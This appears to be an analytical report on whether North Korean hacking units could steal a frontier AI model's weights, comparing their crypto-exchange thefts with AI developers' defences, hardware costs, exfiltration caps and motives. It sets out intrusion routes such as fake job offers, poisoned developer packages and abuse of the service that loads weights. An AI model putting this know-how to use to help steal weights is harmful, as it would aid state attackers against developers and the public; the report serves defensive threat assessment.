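North Korean hackers have more experience of extortion. Andariel has locked hospital computers for ransom, and some IT workers have threatened to publish their employers' data. But a hospital pays to get its computers working, whereas an AI developer would still have its model and would be paying only for a promise not to sell or publish the weights. It could not check that the thief had deleted every copy. American sanctions also bar American companies from paying North Korea.

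### Hardware for a trillion parameters

Large models usually run on graphics processors, which work fastest when the weights fit in their own memory. The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 80 GB. A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which the estimate below assumes adds a quarter to the total:

number of chips = parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.25 ÷ 80 billion bytes, rounded up

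| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Memory needed | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 0.625 TB | 8 |
| 1 | 1 TB | 1.25 TB | 16 |
| 2 | 2 TB | 2.5 TB | 32 |

These chips usually come eight to a server, so one to four servers could run a single copy. The half-byte version would probably give somewhat worse answers, because it stores each weight less precisely.

Getting controlled chips and people who can keep them running is harder than paying for them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 16 chips would cost $480,000, or about 0.02 per cent of the $2.35 billion in the Binance thieves' wallets on 20 November. Smuggled chips cost more, but even ten times that price would be affordable.

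An ordinary server with more than a terabyte of standard memory could also run some models, but slowly. Mistral Large 3 uses about 6 per cent of its parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model with the same design would have to read about 61 GB from memory per token. A good server processor reads roughly 400 GB a second, which allows at most six or seven tokens a second. One person could chat with a model at that speed, but it would be very slow for automated hacking, which involves reading long files and taking many steps.

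### The chips North Korea is known to have

The evidence about North Korea's chips is limited. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* describes a study by a South Korean research institute, the Institute for National Security Strategy. The study relies on papers by North Korean scientists, some of whom used an NVIDIA card that American rules prohibit exporting to North Korea.

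NVIDIA has never sold a GeForce RTX 2700, the card Patrick names. He probably means the RTX 2070, a 2018 gaming card with 8 GB of memory. Holding a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take 157 of them, with the same allowance for working memory.

The headline also goes further than the research. The papers covered facial recognition, tracking several moving objects, voice synthesis and accent identification. The institute warned that such techniques could help with deepfakes and crypto theft, but Patrick gives no example of anyone using the cards to steal.

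Academic papers show which chips civilian institutes have, but they are weak evidence that hacking units lack better ones, because those units have no reason to publish what equipment they have. The chips also wouldn't have to be in North Korea. Andariel rented servers from a cloud company to store stolen files, and many North Korean IT workers live in China. But a cloud company can close an account, so thieves who ran stolen weights on rented chips could lose access to the chips, much as they would lose a stolen login.

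### Kimsuky's local models

In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, the political intelligence group, had set up three systems for running language models on its own computers. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) names them as Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. The systems can work offline and look up passages in a collection of documents before answering. Kimsuky had also gathered speech-to-text software, the coding assistant Cursor, and tools for building AI into its own programs.

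The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* calls Ollama, GPT4All and Msty open models, but they are programs for running models that other people have trained. Genians found that Kimsuky was focusing on fitting existing AI into its work rather than creating models from scratch. The press accounts do not name the models, but they were probably small, since all three programs are designed to work on ordinary computers.

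The Next Web describes the local systems as a way to avoid commercial providers, which log what users do and can block them. This fits the offline set-up, but Cursor is a commercial product, so the group apparently did not avoid such companies altogether. The Next Web also cautions that nobody has independently verified Genians' findings.

If Genians is right, at least one North Korean unit wants models that no provider can switch off, which is the main advantage of stolen weights. But a group with enough hardware to run a stolen trillion-parameter model could already run Mistral Large 3, which anyone may download. Kimsuky's use of desktop software may mean that it lacks such hardware, or that small models are good enough for phishing documents and sorting stolen files.

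### Whether a stolen model would pay

Recorded Future makes the case for a financial motive. It argues that every stage of a crypto theft takes a lot of labour, from researching targets to laundering the proceeds, and that a strong model could let junior operators work like senior ones and cut weeks from the planning. It adds that any model of similar ability would serve the purpose as well as Mythos.

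Recorded Future reports that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks breaches of sanctions on North Korea, counted $2.8 billion stolen from crypto companies between January 2024 and September 2025, or about $1.6 billion a year. The amount stolen probably wouldn't rise in step with productivity, because most of the money comes from a few huge thefts, and few companies hold as much as Binance or Bybit. If it did, a productivity gain of 20 to 30 per cent would bring in another $320 million to $480 million a year.

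The argument is also about access to a model rather than its weights. Hackers could get the same help through a stolen account or a contractor's login, without needing their own chips, until the provider noticed and shut them out.

The counter-argument is that stealing coins pays more, and sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign against a crypto company has a one in ten chance of bringing in $300 million, about as much as the DMM Bitcoin, Drift and KelpDAO thefts each did. The campaign would then bring in $30 million on average. To match that, a weight theft with a 3.6 per cent chance of success would have to yield a model worth more than $830 million. Even if coin thefts rose in step with productivity, the stolen model would have to stay useful for about two years to earn that much, and Mistral replaced Large 3 after 11 months.

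North Korean groups also steal large sums without the best AI. According to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*, a separate North Korean operation that the FBI calls FaceStealer has stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. Its hackers mostly play recorded webcam footage of someone the victim knows, and only recently began using deepfakes.

The comparison with coins matters most for TraderTraitor, whose few operators could spend the same months robbing another exchange, and much less for Andariel and Kimsuky, whose main job is spying. A state that has just stolen the equivalent of a sixth of its annual output may also care more about things sanctions stop it from buying, including a model that could help with espionage or weapons research.

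Evidence that North Korea is pursuing AI companies for such reasons is ambiguous. A Chainalysis report reproduced in Asia Times describes North Korea's IT-worker schemes as focusing on "strategically important AI and blockchain companies". But both kinds of company pay well and hire remote engineers, which would attract workers who only wanted the salary.

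## Comparison: which techniques carry over to model weights

North Korean hackers have relied on eleven main techniques to steal coins and files. In the table below, a technique carries over if they have used it against a company with real defences and it would help as much in stealing weights. It carries over in part if it would achieve less at an AI developer, or if the evidence comes from poorly defended victims. It does not carry over if it depends on a property that coins have and weights lack.

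| Technique | Best evidence | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving engineers | Fake interviews and job tests at Binance and Ginco | An engineer who looks after the servers that hold the weights | Carries over |
| Poisoned developer software | The Axios package, which ran in OpenAI's release process | The same packages and coding tools | Carries over |
| Entry through a supplier | Safe (Bybit) and Ginco (DMM Bitcoin) | Cloud companies, data-labelling contractors | In part |
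| Stolen session credentials | Developers at Safe and LayerZero | Logins to the cloud accounts that store weights | In part |
| Movement through internal tools | Binance's AI tool | Coding assistants and tools for running models | Carries over |
| Long study of procedures | Bangladesh Bank, Drift | Learning where the weights are and who may read them | In part |
| Abuse of a legitimate approval system | Binance's signing service, Bybit's approval page | The service that loads weights onto servers | In part |
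| Quick final act | About 20 minutes at Binance | Copying the whole file before staff can react | Does not carry over |
| Bulk copying | Over 3 TB, allegedly, from the Oregon contractor | Copying the weight file | In part |
| Hiding traces | The restored web page at Safe | Concealing a very large outgoing transfer | In part |
| Laundering | The Bybit and Binance coins | None, since a thief needs chips or a buyer instead | Does not carry over |

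### Getting in

Deceiving engineers is the easiest technique to judge. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg in an article republished by The Straits Times that TraderTraitor picks out employees with high-level access and pursues them with lucrative job offers. "Their bread and butter is the human part," he said. AI companies compete hard for staff, so an engineer there would find a recruiter's message normal.

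Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, said the hackers targeted hundreds of employees and systems over months or years and eventually compromised a few, according to Help Net Security. Zhao is a shareholder, and the loss is easier to excuse if the hackers were relentless, although he also called some details embarrassing. Taken literally, his description implies a success rate of very roughly 1 per cent per target. If each approach had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, hackers who approached 50 engineers would have a 39 per cent chance of deceiving at least one, rising to 87 per cent with 200 engineers.

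Tricking employees into running malware doesn't need rare technical skill. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected to Binance's phrase "zero-day malware" and wrote that the thieves had simply convinced two employees to download and run malicious software.

North Korean hackers also use fake job offers to target companies that hold secrets rather than cryptocurrency. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 the security firm ESET tracked a wave of such offers to three defence companies in central and south-eastern Europe, some of which work on drones. In August 2026 Check Point found Lazarus combining fake offers with a Windows flaw then unknown to Microsoft, mostly against the defence sector. These cases are closer to weight theft than the cryptocurrency thefts are, because the hackers were presumably after information.

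Anthropic's security standard excludes from its scope state attackers who can combine several unknown flaws. The Windows flaw is only a single flaw, but it suggests that some North Korean hackers are closer to that group than the coin thefts alone would indicate.

Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra concluded that companies must control what staff can download and run on work laptops. Anthropic says that it allows only approved programs to run, which should stop some fake coding tests. It has not said publicly how strictly it can apply this rule to engineers, who write and run new code all day.

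Poisoned software has already reached a leading AI developer, since the compromised version of Axios ran at OpenAI. Recorded Future describes another attack that month through AI developers' own tools, in which the group TeamPCP poisoned Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and through it reached LiteLLM, which has 95 million downloads a month. Google's analysts did not tie the LiteLLM attack to North Korea, so it is evidence that this route into AI companies works, but not that North Korea has used it twice.

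Breaking in through a supplier carries over only partly to model weights because suppliers play a different role in the two industries. Crypto companies often let a supplier run part of the process for approving transactions. Bybit's signers relied on Safe's web page to see what they were approving, so the thieves never had to enter Bybit's network. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million from a wallet managed by another company, Liminal Custody, according to Shinde.

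Most of an AI developer's suppliers, like the contractors who accessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview, never handle the developer's model weights. The main exceptions are the cloud companies whose servers run the models. At Safe and LayerZero, however, the thieves used a software developer's stolen login to enter the victim's own cloud accounts. Breaking into the cloud company itself would be a different and probably much harder operation.

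### Moving around inside

Stolen sessions worked for about two weeks at Safe. Anthropic requires hourly logins for its most powerful cloud accounts, so a thief would have to keep control of the employee's computer and steal a new session after each login. Session theft would still be useful for looking around or copying something quickly, but much less useful for copying a file over many weeks.

Movement through internal tools carries over, although the evidence is thin. The only published case in which North Korean hackers used a company's AI tool to take over other engineers' machines happened at Binance, which has not explained how they did it. Alex Pruden, chief executive of the digital-asset security firm Project Eleven, expects companies to spend more on protecting such tools. He warned in *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* that the tools "can be turned against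 you very, very quickly". His company would benefit from that spending, but the risk is clear, because an intruder who controls a tool that can act on many engineers' computers can use it to reach those computers too.

The hackers' patient study of a victim's procedures would be as useful at an AI developer as at an exchange, but some of their preparation depends on the public ledger. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* describes how the thieves tested an early version of their program on two wallets on the day of the theft. They rehearsed the final version on a third wallet about four hours beforehand, and the test money went back to them. TRM saw similar preparation before the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts.

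A blockchain works the same way for everyone, so the thieves could rehearse the last step without touching Binance. Nobody can rehearse against an AI developer's traffic monitoring from outside, so a weight thief would have to attempt the hardest step for the first time inside the victim's network, where a mistake could set off an alarm.

### Abusing the approval system

At Binance, the thieves gained the most by getting the exchange's own signing service to sign for them. The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that a private key had leaked, and TRM's reconstruction supports this. The thieves could have obtained their permission on Ethereum by tricking someone into signing it, but they also drained wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. TRM concluded that the signing system itself had signed for them.

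*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) attributes the system's exposure to automatic signing. An exchange's customers want their money quickly, so it signs payments from its hot wallets around the clock without asking a person. The wallet at the centre of the theft had made 18.9 million outgoing payments. Donnelly also claims that thieves robbed Bitget in the same way in September. If so, North Korean hackers have abused signing systems twice in five weeks. But Donnelly was writing only a day after the Binance theft, when little about either case was public.

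An AI developer's nearest equivalent to an exchange's signing service is the service that loads weights onto the servers that run the model. This service has to be able to read the whole file, so an intruder who controlled it would not have to break into the storage. An exchange has to pay strangers at addresses it has often never seen before, whereas a developer sends full weights only to its own data centres and those of a few cloud companies, so it can refuse every other destination without inconveniencing customers. Anthropic lists restrictions on cloud storage locations among its controls.

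Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to weights. Multiple approvals are not a reliable defence, since three people approved the transaction that emptied Bybit's wallet, and WazirX's wallet needed several signatures. But Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine payment because their screens showed false details. People who approve access to weights have to decide whether a colleague needs the file, and they can ask the colleague. A thief would need a convincing reason as well as a compromised machine. Deceiving approvers carries over in part, since it could let a thief read the weights but not necessarily get any further.

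### One short message against a very large file

The main objection to the analogy is that a thief may have to stay hidden for much longer to steal weights than to steal coins. Stealing coins takes one or a few authorised messages, and the thief no longer needs to avoid detection once they are sent. Binance's alarms went off within minutes, and the thieves still left with billions. Stealing weights means moving a file of perhaps a terabyte, and if that takes weeks, the thief has to stay hidden the whole time.

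A defender of the analogy has two replies. First, intruders who control an authorised service may not need to break the storage's protections, as the signing service at Binance illustrates. Second, detecting a theft of weights after the copy is complete recovers nothing. Issuers froze about 44 per cent of the assets stolen from Binance, but nobody can freeze a file on a thief's own disk.

The reply about detection is correct and important, because a weight thief has to stay hidden only until the copying ends, and could copy openly if he finished before staff stopped him. Whether he could do that depends on how quickly staff react and whether the company limits outgoing traffic. The table uses three reaction times from real incidents, a 1 TB file, and an invented limit of 10 GB a day.

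| Time until staff stop the copying | Speed needed to copy 1 TB in that time | Share copied under a limit of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, as long as the main phase of the Binance theft | 6.7 gigabits per second | 0.01 per cent |
| 90 minutes, as long as Anthropic took to cut off the contractors in April | 1.5 gigabits per second | 0.06 per cent |
| 3 hours, when a later wave of transfers was still leaving Binance | 0.7 gigabits per second | 0.13 per cent |

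An ordinary data-centre connection can reach all three speeds. At a company without a limit, a theft that set off alarms could therefore still succeed, and the objection would fail. With a working limit, a thief who set off an alarm would leave with only a tiny fraction of the file, which is of little use unless complete. To get all of it, he would have to copy undetected for about 100 days.

Controlling an authorised service helps the thief only if the limit does not apply to that service. The service most likely to be exempt is the one that sends full copies of the weights to new data centres, so he would most want to control that one.

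The speed of the final step does not carry over to model weights, although weights could in principle be stolen quickly. All the evidence that North Korean hackers steal quickly involves signed messages. At the rate of the Oregon theft, the fastest bulk theft on record, stealing a terabyte would take about 700 times as long as the main phase at Binance. The hackers may have been slow in Oregon because they had no reason to hurry, but nobody has published a case in which they moved a terabyte in hours.

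Bulk copying carries over in part. North Korean hackers have evidently done it, but against weakly defended victims. Investigators attribute most of these thefts to a different unit, Andariel, so TraderTraitor would have to learn the skill, borrow people who have it, or do without.

It is harder to judge whether the thieves could hide a theft of model weights. At Bybit they restored the original web page within two minutes, and at LayerZero the altered servers kept giving correct answers to the monitoring tools. Both methods concealed small changes on machines that the thieves controlled. A large outgoing transfer also passes through network equipment that they may not control, and that equipment can count the bytes regardless of what the server reports. Hackers copied data from South Korea's courts for two years, but this proves only that they can stay hidden where nobody measures outgoing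 traffic. Hiding would be much harder at an AI developer that measures this traffic separately from its servers.

### Whether an exchange is a fair stand-in

Exchanges and AI developers both keep something very valuable close to the internet, and tampered software has got into both Binance and OpenAI. AI developers may be even more exposed to such tampering, because much of the software for training and running models is open source and changes quickly. RAND lists tampering with this software as a separate route to the weights. Most of its experts agreed that nobody really knows how feasible the AI-specific routes are.

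Crypto exchanges and AI developers differ more in what a thief can see from outside. Hackers can look up an exchange's wallets on the ledger and sometimes identify the employees who control them, according to *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers*. An AI developer's storage isn't on any public list. Its staff are easier to find, since many AI researchers publish under their own names.

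It is unclear whether crypto exchanges or AI developers have fewer people with dangerous access. Binance reportedly gave only a limited number of engineers direct control of the wallets. AI developers generally don't publish how many staff can read their weights. The number could be small, since most work on a model doesn't require the whole file. But engineers often want more access than they need because it speeds up their work, and only the developer knows how often it refuses.

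An exchange can also limit its losses by storing coins in many places. Binance kept most of its reserves because they were stored elsewhere. But each copy of a model's weights is complete, so storing copies in more places gives a thief more chances to steal the whole model. RAND lists less secure extra copies of sensitive data among the routes to stealing weights.

AI developers can accept strict controls more easily than cryptocurrency exchanges can. Jonathan Alexander of OpenZeppelin says that some cryptocurrency advocates see transaction limits and automatic reviews of spending as violations of privacy. He disagrees, but their attitude helps explain why exchanges lack circuit breakers. A cap on how much of a model's weights may leave the data center raises no such objection, and customers wouldn't notice it because they receive only the model's answers. North Korean hackers would therefore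 probably find the last step, getting the weights out, harder at a developer with such a cap than the exchange thefts suggest.

Exchanges have more practice against these hackers. Pruden says that security staff in the industry "live in a world of constant warfare". According to The Block, many of the 57 threats that Binance stopped used the same tricks as the attack that worked. No AI developer has published a comparable count. A developer that has faced fewer attempts may have weaker security habits, such as reporting suspicious recruiters, than Binance had.

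Thefts from large exchanges are a good guide to whether North Korean hackers could get into an AI developer's network and move around in it, but they are weak evidence about whether the hackers could get the weights out. Andariel's thefts from defence contractors are better evidence about getting files out, though most of those contractors were badly defended. No known victim had both strong defences and a very large file that the thieves needed in full.

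### Who thinks North Korea threatens AI developers

Recorded Future makes the most direct published case that North Korea is a threat to AI developers. It argues that North Korea could get in through a contractor's employee who misuses their access, a worker hired under a false identity, or a compromised supplier. It also criticizes the AI policy debate for concentrating on the United States and China, and urges governments to treat access to powerful AI as a sanctions matter, as they already do with missile technology.

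However, it is about access to a model rather than theft of the weights, and only one of its three examples is North Korean. The contractor case involved what it calls Discord hobbyists, and TeamPCP was behind the supplier case. The North Korean example is the scheme that places IT workers in foreign companies, mainly to earn salaries.

Anthropic warned investors about similar threats when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions state-sponsored hackers who might get at its models, insiders, and people who might seek a job under a false identity to reach confidential information. The false-identity warning closely resembles the North Korean scheme. But the only state-sponsored incident that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing involved a Chinese group,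 which misused Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025. A company selling shares also lists every risk that might later lead to a lawsuit, so a threat's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

Other warnings are broader. In *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, Collins (2026) attributes a large share of attacks on technology companies to North Korea, but he also describes hackers who take jobs at Western firms and send their salaries home. A count that includes these salary schemes would be a poor measure of the threat to weights. RAND cites North Korea's cyber budget alongside American and Chinese figures to show how much states invest, but North Korea looks small in that comparison. A former FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, about 21 times the 8,400 cyber personnel that South Korea's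 military counts in the North.

The main reasons for doubt come from people who study the hackers, although they were not discussing weights. Park Seong-su of the security firm Zscaler told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor goes after crypto-related businesses and "looks for a big haul". Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, calls North Korea's cyber programme a "state-directed criminal enterprise" with revenue as a core objective. Weights are hard to sell, so a group working mainly for revenue would have little reason to steal them.

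Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, thinks North Korea already had hackers who could have robbed Binance before modern AI existed, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz. If the best operators could steal $6.3 billion without a frontier model, they have less reason to risk spending months trying to steal one. Carlsen partly disagrees. He thinks TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest that it already uses AI heavily, which could mean either that the group values AI enough to steal a better model or that it is satisfied with what it can get now.

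Recorded Future's point that any model of comparable ability would do also gives the doubters some support, because North Korea could use one that is free to download. Kimsuky's local models may be a step in that direction. The Next Web says AI makes the regime's campaigns against developers cheaper to run at scale, and a modest model can do much of that work.

Official and expert warnings about copying American models, including the American agencies' accusations of September 2026 and Jacob Coxon's claim about spies, have also focused on China. China has far more money, people and chips than North Korea, and its own AI companies could use stolen weights immediately.

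The doubts are convincing about TraderTraitor's present aims but weaker about the rest of the intelligence bureau. Andariel and Kimsuky steal information the state wants, whether or not anyone can sell it. Ciglic also says that the programme mixes espionage, warfare and organised crime, so a group that usually steals money might accept a different task. North Korea's hackers have changed targets before, moving from banks to exchanges. Many of the people on both sides work for companies that sell security products, which gain more from describing the hackers as dangerous than as uninterested. It is therefore notable when their staff stress how narrow the hackers' aims are.

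### What the absence of a known attempt is worth

No government, developer or security firm has publicly reported a North Korean attempt to steal a frontier model's weights. How strongly this suggests that North Korea hasn't tried depends on how often such an attempt would become public. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that it had tried should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent if 80 per cent of attempts would become public, but only to about 44 per cent if 20 per cent would.

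The lower rate of publicity is probably more realistic for spying. According to RAND, most advanced state-backed intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Three North Korean groups attacked South Korean contractors in 2022 and 2023, and none of the contractors knew until the police started investigating. A large coin theft, by contrast, appears on a public ledger whether or not the victim wants it to. So the public record overrepresents skills whose results can't be hidden, and North Korea's hackers may look more like pure coin thieves than they are.

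AI developers have been fairly open about the incidents they noticed. OpenAI disclosed the Axios incident within ten days, although it believed nothing had been lost. A developer that caught North Korean hackers copying its weights would probably have to tell the government and might well tell the public. But hackers caught earlier would leave few clues to their purpose. A fake recruiter whom an engineer ignores, or malware that a security team removes on the first day, looks the same whether the hackers wanted weights, source code or the engineer's own cryptocurrency.

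North Korean hackers have approached the AI industry, but neither Jade Sleet's fake recruiting nor the job applications that Amazon blocked are evidence of interest in weights. Vangelis Stykas's copy of one group's records, which lists 1,640 companies, might be more informative because it comes from the attackers and so doesn't depend on victims noticing anything. However, press accounts name only a few of the companies.

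The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A fast, unconcealed copy of a whole model would set off alarms at any developer that monitors its outgoing traffic, so the developer would probably know by now. A slow copy taken through a trusted account might not have been discovered yet, but it would be harder for North Korea, whose hackers are not known to have kept one going against a well-defended company.
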